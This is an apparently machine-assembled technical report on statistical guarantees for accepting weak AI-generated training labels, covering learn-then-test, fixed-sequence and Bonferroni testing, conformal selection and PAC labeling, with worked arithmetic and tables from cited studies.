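$$P\big(R(\lambda) \le \alpha \text{ for every certified } \lambda\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Because the statement covers all certified thresholds at once, the developer can look at the same calibration data again and choose any of them. The developer usually chooses the loosest one, which keeps the most labels. If no threshold is certified, the developer accepts none of the labels.

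Setting δ at 10% means that, before anyone has seen the result, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold. A developer who already holds a certified threshold can't conclude that it has a 90% chance of being safe. In the earlier example of a pure-noise trust score, with 10% of the labels wrong and α at 5%, every threshold is unsafe. The procedure certifies a threshold for at most one calibration set in ten, but every threshold it certifies has a 10% error rate.

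### The p-value

Fix a threshold before looking at the calibration set. Whether a calibration label passes depends only on its own trust score, so the labels that pass are independent draws from the population of accepted labels, and each is wrong with probability $R(\lambda)$. If $n$ of them pass, the number of wrong ones among the $n$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin:

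$$K \mid N = n \ \sim\ \text{Bin}\big(n, R(\lambda)\big)$$

This would not hold if the developer chose the threshold by looking at the errors. For instance, if they always placed it just above a wrong label, the accepted set would look cleaner than it is.

Suppose $k$ of the $n$ accepted calibration labels are wrong. The exact binomial p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α:

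$$p = P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le k\big) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The p-value is valid because a count this low is even less likely if the true rate is above α. It is valid for every possible $n$, so it is also valid when $n$ is random. With 100 accepted labels, 5 errors and a 10% target, $p$ is 0.058, which passes at δ = 10%. A sixth error would raise it to 0.117, which fails (own arithmetic). Developers also commonly run the same test by computing the Clopper–Pearson upper limit (an exact confidence limit for a proportion) and checking that it is at most α.

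Many papers use cruder p-values, which come from general inequalities. Writing $\hat r = k/n$ for the observed error rate, and assuming it is below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$p = \exp\!\big(-2n(\alpha-\hat r)^2\big)$$

It treats every error rate as if it were as variable as a fair coin, although an event with a 5% chance varies much less. A sharper inequality, also due to Hoeffding, replaces the squared distance with the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two coins are:

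$$p = \exp\!\big(-n\,h(\hat r,\alpha)\big), \qquad h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use by default, is the smaller of this number and $e$ (about 2.718) times the binomial sum. It works for any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of unit tests that a program fails. When a label is either right or wrong, the factor $e$ is unnecessary, and they use the exact binomial p-value instead.

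### Testing many thresholds

If a developer tests 100 unsafe thresholds at the 10% level, the chance that at least one passes by luck is far more than 10%, unless all the tests depend on nearly the same labels. The Bonferroni correction instead tests each of the m thresholds at level δ/m. Each unsafe threshold then passes with probability at most δ/m, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

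In the example of 100 accepted labels and a 10% target, an uncorrected test allows five errors, while a Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds allows only one (own arithmetic). This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same labels and usually succeed or fail together.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this with a method they called selection with guaranteed risk. It sorts the $m$ calibration examples by confidence and searches for the best threshold by bisection. If the exact upper limit at the middle threshold is below the target, the search moves to looser thresholds, and otherwise to stricter ones. The search tests only about $\log_2 m$ thresholds (12 for 3,000 examples), so the method divides δ by that number instead of by $m$.

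On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% with δ at 0.1%. Their model answered 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues restate the guarantee for automatic labelling. But the proof treats the 12 thresholds as fixed, whereas the search picks each one after seeing the errors at the previous one. The search could therefore have tested many other thresholds, which a correction for 12 doesn't cover.

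Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest. The procedure then tests each threshold in turn at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies every threshold that passed.

A threshold is unsafe if its true error rate exceeds α. The list and the data distribution determine which unsafe threshold comes first, and although nobody knows which one it is, it doesn't depend on the calibration set. The walk must certify this threshold before it can certify any other unsafe one, and it does so with probability at most δ. The chance of a false certification is therefore at most δ for the whole list, however long it is. The argument doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily from one threshold to the next, although a steady rise helps the walk get far.

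### Order and starting point

The argument fails if the developer sets the order after looking at the results. Someone who computes 100 p-values and starts the walk at the smallest will pass the first step whenever any of the 100 thresholds looks good by luck. The harmful step is then whichever threshold happened to look good in the data, rather than one fixed in advance.

Any order for testing the thresholds is valid if it is set in advance, but a bad order can fail to certify any threshold. This can happen when testing starts with the strictest thresholds. The labels they accept have the highest trust scores and should be the most reliable, but there may be too few of them for the test to pass. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which studies a system that silences false alarms in intensive care, reports that testing in this order stopped at the first threshold in 15 of 18 runs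 because that threshold silenced no alarms.

A slightly later start can also fail. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), on when to trust the consensus of medical language models, points out that a single wrong answer among the few highest-scoring questions ends the walk before any threshold is certified. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the true error rate at the starting threshold is 2%. If the walk starts with 22 accepted labels, it allows no errors and fails immediately 36% of the time. If it starts with 100, it allows five errors and fails immediately less than 2% of the time (own arithmetic).

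For this reason, *Unanimously Wrong* and the work on alarms both use a Bonferroni correction over a grid of thresholds, which can still certify a threshold despite one unlucky label near the top. The walk did better in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026). Across 300 calibration runs at the main target, a Bonferroni correction never certified a policy, while walks in two orders fixed in advance certified one in 23 and 22 runs. Both methods had low success rates, and there was little calibration data to spare.

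In a compromise that Angelopoulos and colleagues call the multi-start version, the developer names several starting points in advance, say five, and runs a separate walk from each at level δ/5. A failure near the top then stops only one of the walks. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this method to language models that may decline to answer. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) instead learns a good order from separate training data, which is allowed because the order doesn't depend on the calibration set.

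Authors commonly skip thresholds that accept too few calibration examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop those with fewer than 25, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) skips any threshold that could not pass the test even with no errors. These rules depend on how many calibration labels are accepted, not on which ones are wrong. The argument above does not strictly cover them, because the first unsafe threshold the walk tests can then vary with the sample (own observation). The effect is probably small, and it is easy to avoid for weak labels. The developer already has a trust score for every label in the pool, so they can use those scores to fix the list of thresholds before drawing the calibration set. For example, the walk might start at the threshold that accepts 5% of the pool and move down in steps of 1%.

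The rule for accepting labels must also stay the same after the test. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this in *CARE*, using a system that points doctors to important sentences missing from a medical summary. A sentence must pass two thresholds, one for importance and one for how likely it is to be missing. Calibrating one threshold and then adding the other can break the guarantee, so they test pairs of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. The same problem arises if a developer calibrates a trust threshold and then also requires two supervisors to agree, or drops the easiest questions. The extra filter may remove more correct labels than wrong ones, and the certified error rate no longer applies to the labels that remain.

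### A worked case with chess labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide the clearest case of threshold calibration in weak-to-strong training itself. Their weak supervisor proposes moves in chess puzzles, and a small network gives each move a trust score. They took 3,000 puzzles with known solutions as a calibration set and chose α = δ = 10%. For each threshold they computed the Hoeffding upper limit

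$$U(\theta) = \hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n(\theta)}}$$

and they picked the loosest threshold with $U(\theta) \le 0.1$. This was 0.895. It accepted 16.1% of the remaining pool, and the share of wrong labels among those stayed below 10%. (They did not use this threshold to train their students.)

The calculation tests each of 3,000 thresholds at the full 10% level and then picks one, without a Bonferroni correction or the stopping rule of fixed-sequence testing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge this. When they applied the correction for 3,000 thresholds, the lowest upper limit was about 0.151, and no threshold passed. They therefore published 0.895 with what they call a per-threshold guarantee, which holds for a threshold fixed in advance or chosen on separate data. The low error rate in the rest of the pool is good evidence about this one dataset, but the calibration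 does not prove that the chosen threshold is safe with 90% confidence.

One of the two remedies they propose is to test a coarser grid of about 100 thresholds, but this can't work with the Hoeffding limit. Reducing the number of thresholds from 3,000 to 100 multiplies the added margin by 0.82, so each upper limit stays at least 0.82 times its earlier value, and the lowest is still above 0.123. Any grid of ten or more thresholds would fail (own arithmetic).

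The problem is the Hoeffding inequality, which allows at most 24 errors among the roughly 474 calibration labels (about 15.8%) that passed the threshold. The table compares the four p-values at 24 errors, the worst case (own arithmetic).

| p-value | 24 errors among 474 | Most errors allowed, one fixed threshold | Most errors allowed, Bonferroni over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.099 | 24 | 6 |
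| Relative entropy | 0.00045 | 34 | 25 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.00019 | 35 | 26 |
| Exact binomial | 0.00007 | 38 | 27 |

A Bonferroni correction over 100 thresholds requires a p-value of at most 0.001. Every method in the table except plain Hoeffding gives a p-value well below that. With the correction, the exact test allows 27 errors, more than the 24 that Hoeffding allows without it. So a developer who had fixed a grid of 100 thresholds in advance and used the exact test would probably have certified a threshold close to 0.895, with the same 3,000 reference labels and the full guarantee. Correcting for all 3,000 thresholds requires a p-value of at most about 0.00003, and the p-value for 24 errors would be slightly above that.

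Fixed-sequence testing requires only a p-value of at most 0.1 at each step, and the p-value at the 0.895 threshold easily meets that too. Whether the procedure would have reached 0.895 depends on the error counts at the stricter thresholds. If it had, it might well have continued to looser ones, since the exact test at the 0.1 level allows up to 38 errors among 474 labels.

The other remedy is to choose a threshold on half of the calibration set and test it on the other half, which needs no correction because only one threshold is tested. At a threshold of 0.895, the second half would have about 237 accepted labels, with about 12 errors if the error rate is the same. The threshold would probably pass the exact test, which allows up to 17 errors, but would probably fail the Hoeffding test, which allows only 7 (own arithmetic).

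### Experience with model judges and structured outputs

The method has a longer record outside weak-to-strong training. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used it to decide when to accept a language model's verdict on which of two responses people would prefer. This resembles the weak-label problem because such verdicts often serve as training labels. The trust score is the model's confidence, the reference label is the majority view of human annotators, and a fixed-sequence test with exact binomial limits sets the threshold.

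They also chained judges together. A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model. Each of the three judges has its own threshold, tested at δ/3, so the overall chance of failure stays at δ. On pairs of summaries, with 500 calibration examples, a target of 90% agreement with people and δ at 10%, they repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data:

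| Method | Comparisons judged | Splits that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated confidence of at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chain of three judges, fixed-sequence test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Without a test (middle row), about half of the splits miss the target. The loosest threshold that looks acceptable tends to have a true disagreement rate close to 10%, so chance decides which side of the target it falls on. The chain of judges had only two percentage points less coverage and a much higher success rate, though this is partly due to its use of three models and a better confidence score. On conversations with chat assistants, the chain met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits, and the strongest model handled only 17.5% of the comparisons the chain judged.

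The printed proof has a small gap. It shows that the upper limit is valid at a fixed threshold, but then applies it to the threshold the procedure chose. The argument about the first unsafe threshold fills the gap, provided the list of thresholds is fixed in advance and starts at one that enough calibration examples meet. Taken literally, the paper's rule requires every stricter threshold to pass the test too, including those that accept nothing, so no threshold could ever qualify.

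Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied language models that extract names from text, fill in structured records, answer questions or classify inputs. Kotte uses the name "conformal risk control" for a fixed-sequence test. The test goes down a grid of 200 thresholds, considers only those with at least 20 accepted examples, and stops at the first whose upper limit exceeds the target. It therefore gives the learn-then-test guarantee, which differs from the one in the previous section. Because the name can refer to either method, readers comparing results need to check which one a paper means.

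Kotte's experiments covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At targets below 20%, Hoeffding limits certified 51 of them, limits that account for the observed variance certified 72, and a method based on sequential betting certified 80. As in the chess arithmetic, a sharper test certified more from the same data.

Most combinations failed for a simpler reason, which is that the models were wrong too often. If a share μ of all labels is wrong, the accepted labels can include at most the 1 − μ that are right. To keep the error rate at α, at least a share 1 − α of the accepted labels must be right. So the developer can accept at most

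$$\frac{1-\mu}{1-\alpha}$$

of the pool, however good the trust score and however large the calibration set. On one set of open questions the models were wrong about 80% of the time, and a 10% target would force a developer to reject at least 78% of their answers. One of the chess supervisors in *Trust Functions* found the right move in 28.5% of puzzles. At a 10% target, a developer could use at most 31.7% of its labels (own arithmetic). A rough estimate of μ therefore tells the developer, before any calibration, how much of the pool is out of reach.

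### How many reference labels?

The smallest possible p-value comes from a sample without errors. If all $n$ accepted calibration labels are correct, the exact p-value is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so a threshold can pass only if

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Bedi and colleagues use this formula to calculate that they need at least 19 documents for a 15% target with δ at 5%. The next table gives the figures for δ at 10%. Its last column is more realistic. It gives the number of accepted calibration labels that a single fixed threshold needs for about a 90% chance of passing the exact test when the true error rate is half the target. All figures in the table are my own arithmetic.

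| Target α | No errors, exact test | No errors, Hoeffding | No errors, exact test with Bonferroni over 100 | True error rate half of α, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 116 | 66 | about 190 |
| 5% | 45 | 461 | 135 | about 380 |
| 1% | 230 | 11,513 | 688 | about 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 1,151,293 | 6,905 | about 19,000 |

Reducing the target error rate tenfold requires about ten times as many checked labels with the exact test but a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes Hoeffding's inequality impractical for low error rates.

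These counts include only accepted labels, and a random calibration set also contains labels that the threshold rejects, so the number of reference labels to buy is the accepted count divided by the acceptance rate. At a 16% acceptance rate, the 380 accepted labels for a 5% target require about 2,400 reference labels, and the 1,900 for a 1% target require about 12,000. A 0.1% target would require well over 100,000, which is probably more than any developer would pay experts to check on hard material.

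The number of labels required also depends on how far the true error rate is below the target. For a 5% target, it rises from about 380 accepted labels when the true rate is 2.5% to roughly 2,800 when the true rate is 4%. When money for checking is short, improving the trust score may therefore help more than checking more labels, because a better score lowers the error rate among labels above the threshold and also lets more labels pass.

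These numbers are modest compared with those for the repairs to conformal risk control. With 1,000 reference labels and a 16% acceptance rate, the general error term of Aldirawi and colleagues added 35 percentage points to the bound. Learn-then-test would have 160 accepted labels, and it certifies a 5% target at one fixed threshold if at most four of them are wrong (own arithmetic). Methods that estimate their own instability have much smaller error terms, but they don't clearly beat learn-then-test. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one such method with learn-then-test on 12 pairs of datasets and models at five targets each. Learn-then-test kept more answers in 51 of the 60 cases, although its guarantee covers the threshold actually in use, while the other method's covers an average over calibration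 sets.

All of these counts assume independent labels. A weak supervisor often produces several labels from one source, such as five answers to the same problem or ten ratings of the same conversation, and if one of them is wrong, the others probably are too. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* found a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem in a pool with 4.74 answers per problem. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 474 such answers carry about as much information as 177 independent ones (own arithmetic). A binomial test that counts all 474 would certify thresholds too easily. Checking one randomly chosen label per problem removes the dependence and requires fewer checks.

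## Can each label be tested separately, with errors controlled across the batch?

Conformal selection computes a p-value for each weak label, then uses all the p-values in the batch to decide how small one must be for acceptance. This keeps the false labelling rate (the expected share of wrong labels among the accepted labels) at or below α. Unlike learn-then-test, the method needs no failure probability or list of candidate thresholds. But it bounds only an average, and the share of wrong labels accepted in a single batch often exceeds α.

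### From single tests to a batch

The p-value from the first section compares a label's trust score with the scores of calibration labels known to be wrong. Accepting only labels with small p-values doesn't by itself limit the share of accepted labels that are wrong.

Jin and Candès (2022) show in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* that single-example guarantees can fail badly after selection. Their model predicted which molecules are active against HIV, in a dataset where only 3% are. They built prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected each molecule whose set contained only the answer "active". The sets had the promised coverage over all molecules, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. At 99% coverage, more than 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive.

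Their remedy, conformal selection, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $j$-th with a cut-off of $\alpha j/m$. It finds the last p-value at or below its cut-off, then accepts its label and all those before it. The cut-off rises with $j$ because accepting more labels allows more wrong ones at the same proportion.

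Huang and colleagues adapted this to machine-generated labels under the name Conformal Labeling. Suppose $n_0$ of the $n$ calibration labels are wrong. If no trust scores are tied, the p-value of label $j$ is

$$\hat p_j = \frac{\#\{\text{wrong calibration labels with a higher trust score}\} + U_j}{n_0+1}$$

where $U_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It replaces the 1 in the earlier formula, so that the p-value of a wrong label is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues then multiply each cut-off by a correction factor:

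$$\frac{\alpha j}{m}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n_0+1}$$

In this example, there are 19 calibration labels, 4 of them wrong, and five new labels, with α set at 20%. The correction factor is 20/5, or 4. All figures in the table were calculated for this report.

| New label, by p-value | Wrong calibration labels above it | $U_j$ | p-value | Uncorrected cut-off | Corrected cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
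| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The fourth p-value is the last to meet its corrected cut-off, so the procedure accepts the first four labels, whereas it would accept none without the correction.

The cut-offs can be read as limits on an estimated error rate. From the calibration set, we estimate that about 5/20, or 25%, of labels are wrong, so we expect 1.25 wrong labels among the five new ones. A wrong label has a 46% chance of a p-value of 0.46 or less, so we expect about 0.58 of the four accepted labels to be wrong, or 14%. Accepting the fifth would raise the estimate to 21%, just over the target.

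### The theorem and the reason for the correction

If the calibration labels and the new labels are i.i.d. and a share μ of all labels is wrong, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{FLR} \le \big[1-(1-\mu)^{n+1}\big]\,\alpha \le \alpha$$

The proof starts from a known property of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. When the procedure is run at level $q$ on a batch of $m$ labels, $m_0$ of which are wrong, its false labelling rate is at most $q\,m_0/m$. This holds for independent p-values and for certain kinds of positive dependence, including the kind found in conformal p-values, which are dependent because they share a calibration set. For example, if the wrong calibration labels happen to have low trust scores, all the new p-values will be low.

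The factor $m_0/m$ makes the uncorrected procedure too strict. If 20% of labels are wrong, running it at 10% bounds the false labelling rate at 2%, so the developer discards good labels to meet a stricter bound than they wanted. The correction divides α by an estimate of the share of wrong labels, $(n_0+1)/(n+1)$. Because $n_0$ and $m_0$ are independent, we can average over them separately. The average of $m_0/m$ is μ, and μ times the average of $(n+1)/(n_0+1)$ equals the expression in square brackets.

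With one choice of score, conformal selection accepts exactly the same labels as the corrected procedure (own derivation), although Huang and colleagues say it can't accommodate the correction. The "clipped" score that Jin and Candès recommend gives every correct calibration label a value too extreme to be counted, so only wrong ones add to the numerator of the p-value. Their denominator is $n+1$ instead of $n_0+1$, so each p-value equals $\hat p_j$ times $(n_0+1)/(n+1)$. Comparing this smaller p-value with $\alpha j/m$ is the same as comparing $\hat p_j$ with the corrected cut-off. In the example, the p-values become 0.0125, 0.03, 0.0425, 0.115 and 0.2075, and the uncorrected cut-offs again admit four labels.

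The equivalence affects which assumptions are needed. Jin and Candès's second theorem uses 1 in place of the random number and applies to exchangeable data without ties. It covers a calibration set drawn without replacement from a fixed library of molecules. Randomly auditing a fixed pool of labels is the same situation, so the guarantee doesn't require the pool to be an i.i.d. sample.

It also shows how conformal selection relates to conformal risk control. With 1 in place of the random number, the procedure picks the loosest threshold at which

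$$\frac{1+\text{accepted wrong calibration labels}}{n+1} \le \alpha\cdot\frac{\text{accepted labels in the pool}}{m}$$

Conformal risk control bounds the joint error rate by keeping the left side below a fixed limit. In conformal selection, the limit is α times the share of the pool accepted (own derivation), so it adjusts automatically to the acceptance rate, which the theorem for conformal risk control didn't allow. Conformal selection bounds the false labelling rate, not the selected error rate.

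### Results on machine-generated labels

Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on seven datasets of images, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different random splits. The calibration set had 1,000 examples for images and multiple-choice questions, and 100 to 300 for the other tasks. For multiple-choice questions the trust score was the probability the model gave its chosen answer. For mathematics and code it depended on the least confident stretches of the model's response. The average share of wrong labels was at or below the target in all 21 combinations of dataset and model, including these three:

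| Labels | Target | Wrong labels before selection | False labelling rate | Share of pool accepted | Share of correct labels accepted | The same, without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), Qwen3-32B | 10% | 21.43% | 10.00% | 72.43% | 82.92% | 12.94% |
| MedMCQA (medicine), Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 40.35% | 9.94% | 21.14% | 31.79% | 15.14% |
| MATH-L5 (hard mathematics), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 5.96% | 4.72% | 51.28% | 51.43% | 0.04% |

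Of the three, the medical questions are the closest to weak supervision, because a small model gets two in five wrong. With a 10% error target, at most 66% of its labels could be accepted even using a perfect trust score (own arithmetic), and 21% were accepted using the actual score.

The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks because the trust score hardly separated correct labels from wrong ones. The procedure accepted 51.28% of all labels and 51.43% of the correct ones. These shares imply that roughly 6% of all the labels accepted over the 1,000 runs were wrong, about the same as with no selection (own arithmetic). The false labelling rate is lower because it weights every run equally, including those that accepted few labels or none.

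Huang and colleagues used Geifman and El-Yaniv's bisection search as their comparison method, and it had an 11.32% error rate on these mathematics problems. It ran with a 20% failure probability and accepted only 1.16% of the labels, about five per run. On the coding problems, which had 100 calibration examples, it accepted between 0.98% and 1.00% of the labels from all three models, close to the 1/101 (0.99%) probability that a new label outscores all 100 calibration labels. So when the search could not certify any threshold, it probably used the strictest one instead of rejecting every label (own inference). If so, the 11.32% error rate is weak evidence of how well a properly certified threshold would have done.

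With more reference labels, the comparison method did reasonably well, accepting 64.73% of the labels on MMLU with an average error rate of 7.61%. A developer who wants a high-probability guarantee instead of an average one accepts fewer labels there, by about eight percentage points of the pool.

The choice of trust score also greatly affected how many correct labels were kept. On MATH-L5 with a small Qwen model and a 2.5% target, the confidence-based score kept 27.18% of the correct labels. A score based on agreement among several sampled answers kept 95.44%, though the labels in that case were also somewhat more accurate to begin with. In large samples, the best possible score ranks labels by their true probability of being correct.

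A developer can train a score for this purpose. *Conformal Alignment* trains a predictor of whether each output of a large pretrained model, such as a radiology report, meets a stated standard, and uses it in conformal selection. Human experts can review the outputs that aren't selected. The training examples must be separate from the calibration set, so a developer with few reference labels has to divide them between training the score and calibrating it.

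### How far a single batch can stray

A developer usually labels a pool once, and the theorem doesn't bound the share of wrong labels in that one batch. Huang and colleagues measured how much it varies on MMLU with a 10% target:

| | 10 reference labels | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with more than 10% wrong | 42.2% | 44.5% | 46.0% | 48.3% |
| Share wrong at the 90th percentile of runs | 21.4% | 15.7% | 13.9% | 11.4% |

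More reference labels bring the error closer to the target, but they don't bring it below the target more often. The procedure uses nearly all of the permitted error, so about half of the runs end up slightly above the target.

An uninformative trust score is more dangerous. Suppose again that the score is pure noise, 10% of labels are wrong, and α is 5%. The theorem still holds, because the procedure accepts no labels in at least half of the runs (own derivation). But when it does accept labels, 10% of them are wrong on average, so the developer gets a training set with twice the target error rate.

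A similar problem arises when the calibration set contains no wrong labels. Then $n_0$ is 0 and each p-value is just the random number $U_j$, regardless of the trust score. The correction factor is $n+1$, so the procedure accepts the whole pool once $\alpha(n+1)$ reaches 1, which at a 5% target takes only 19 checks without an error. If 10% of the pool is wrong, 19 random checks find no errors 13.5% of the time (own arithmetic), and the student then trains on all of the wrong labels. Learn-then-test needs at least 45 correct labels before it accepts anything at this target, with δ at 10%.

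Huang and colleagues observed this on 164 coding problems, of which the model mislabelled one (0.61%). Whenever that problem was not among the 100 calibration examples, the procedure accepted all 64 remaining labels, for an error rate of 1.56% against a target of 1%. They regard this as a success because the procedure kept every correct label. That is reasonable for a nearly perfect labeller, but a weak supervisor may make no errors in a small audit and many in the rest of the pool.

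The bound also covers only the batch as a whole. Huang and colleagues examined three MMLU subjects and found that the error rate for machine learning questions exceeded the 10% target, although the overall rate met it. Running the procedure separately for each subject brought all three rates below 10%. This requires calibration examples with wrong labels from each subject, because the p-values depend on them.

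### Changing the plan after seeing the results

The developer must fix α and the trust score in advance. A developer who gets too few labels at α = 5% might try 10%, then 15%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* tests this practice on data about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, raising α in steps of five percentage points until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The true share of false selections was higher than the final α.

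The same work offers a bound that allows such choices. The ranks of new labels among the calibration labels have a joint distribution that doesn't depend on the data, so a computer can simulate them. Each simulation gives a curve showing how many labels would fall below each p-value cut-off. A curve high enough to lie above a new simulated one with 90% probability then limits the number of wrong labels accepted at every cut-off at once. Dividing by the number actually accepted bounds the false labelling proportion:

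$$P\left(\text{FLP}(t) \le \frac{m\,G(t)}{\max(\text{number accepted at } t,\ 1)} \text{ for every cut-off } t\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $G(t)$ is the height of the limiting curve as a share of the $m$ labels. In the drug experiment, the limit held at every cut-off in 92 of 100 runs, with a 90% guarantee. The bound is loose at any single cut-off because it has to cover all of them.

A developer can change the trust score partway through selection, under stricter rules. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) removes examples one at a time, starting with the least promising, and stops when the estimated error rate among the rest falls to α. After each removal, the developer may use the removed example, including its label if known, to reorder those that remain. The guarantee on the average error rate still holds because the new order uses only permitted information. For weak labels, experts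 could check the removed examples as the process runs, and their answers could improve the trust score for the rest.

### Bounding the whole dataset instead

The probably approximately correct (PAC) labeling method of Candès and colleagues suits a developer who will pay experts to replace the rejected labels. It starts with a machine label and an uncertainty score for every example in a fixed dataset. It then draws examples at random with replacement and buys expert labels for some or all of the draws. If some examples are less likely to get an expert label, the method gives their errors more weight to compensate.

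For each possible uncertainty cut-off, the method uses these expert labels to compute an upper confidence limit on the fraction of the whole dataset that would be mislabeled if it kept every machine label with uncertainty at or below the cut-off. It stops at the first cut-off where this limit exceeds ε, the tolerated error. It keeps the machine labels with uncertainty below that cut-off, and experts label everything else. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a fraction ε of the finished dataset is mislabeled.

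As in fixed-sequence testing, the method needs no correction for the number of cut-offs. The share of wrong machine labels can only grow as the cut-off loosens, so the method keeps too many wrong labels only if it goes past the first cut-off at which the true share exceeds ε. This happens with probability at most δ.

Because the method treats the dataset as fixed, the examples can depend on each other or come from a mixture of sources, and the machine's errors can cluster. The method assumes that the experts are right and requires confidence limits that are valid for finite samples. Candès and colleagues also offer a simpler normal approximation, which is valid only for large samples.

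This bound applies to the joint error rate on one dataset, which can be low even when most machine labels are bad, provided experts supply most of the labels. In the experiments in the next table, ε and δ were both 5%, GPT-4o labelled the texts, and ResNet-152, an image classifier, labelled the photographs. The last column divides the dataset error by the share of machine labels kept (own arithmetic). It gives a range because the published dataset error is the 95th percentile over 1,000 runs while the published share is an average, and runs with more errors probably kept more machine labels.

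| Dataset | Wrong, all machine labels | Machine labels kept | Dataset error | Implied error among machine labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.72% | 13.79% | 4.10% | 21–30% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.79% | 28.09% | 4.57% | 14–16% |
| Misinformation | 18.62% | 18.12% | 3.80% | 14–21% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.69% | 59.64% | 4.73% | about 8% |

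For the news articles, at most about 4% of the labels in the full dataset are wrong, but a fifth to a third of its machine labels are wrong. On misinformation, GPT-4o's stated confidence may not have helped at all, since the labels kept were about as unreliable as the rest.

Huang and colleagues set a 5% limit on dataset error and found that 12.94% of the machine labels kept on ImageNet were wrong when CLIP, a model trained on images and text, did the labelling. On MMLU, where Qwen3-32B did the labelling, 6.93% of the kept machine labels were wrong.

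A developer can still use the PAC guarantee to bound the error rate among the machine labels, by dividing ε by the share of the dataset that keeps its machine labels (own derivation). This bound holds with the same probability as the guarantee and applies to the actual dataset. It is about 8.4% for ImageNet and about 36% for the news articles. As with conformal risk control, the developer learns the bound only after running the procedure.

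Using a second labeller can increase the share of machine labels kept. Candès and colleagues trained a router that sends each news article to either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with a model that produces new uncertainty scores. They could keep machine labels for 41.61% of the articles with this combination, compared with 13.79% using GPT-4o alone and 8.41% using Claude alone. The implied error among the machine labels fell to about 11% (own arithmetic). Training the router requires a separate set of expert labels.

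### What each procedure bounds

If the student trains only on accepted weak labels, the relevant rows below are those for the selected error rate, the false labelling rate and the false labelling proportion. All the procedures assume that the reference labels are correct and that the developer fixed the trust score without using the calibration set.

| Procedure | Quantity bounded | Sense of the bound | Assumption on the data |
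|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Joint error rate | Average over calibration sets | Exchangeable |
| Conformal risk control with a stability term | Selected error rate, up to an added term | Average over calibration sets | Exchangeable, with a known bound on instability |
| Learn-then-test | Selected error rate | Probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets | I.i.d., with thresholds and test order fixed in advance |
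| Conformal selection and Conformal Labeling | False labelling rate | Average over calibration sets and batches | I.i.d., or exchangeable without ties |
| Simultaneous bounds for conformal selection | False labelling proportion at every cut-off | Probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets and batches | Exchangeable without ties |
| PAC labels | Error of the whole dataset, expert labels included | Probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples to check | None beyond random checking of a fixed dataset |

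## When are the checked labels representative of the unchecked ones?

Each of these procedures counts errors among the labels experts have checked and applies the result to the unchecked labels. This is sound if the labels to check are chosen purely at random. A developer can ensure this with a random audit, by first fixing every weak label and trust score and then drawing the calibration set at random from the pool. The guarantees then hold for that pool, wherever its questions came from. But a random draw will sometimes pick a question that no available expert can answer, and weak-to-strong training is meant for material where this happens often.

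### What the random draw achieves

Suppose a developer has a pool of 1,200 questions, each with a weak label and a trust score. Each label is already right or wrong, but the developer doesn't know which. The developer shuffles the pool, sends the first 200 questions to experts and leaves the other 1,000 unchecked. Every order of the questions is equally likely, so the checked and unchecked labels are exchangeable.

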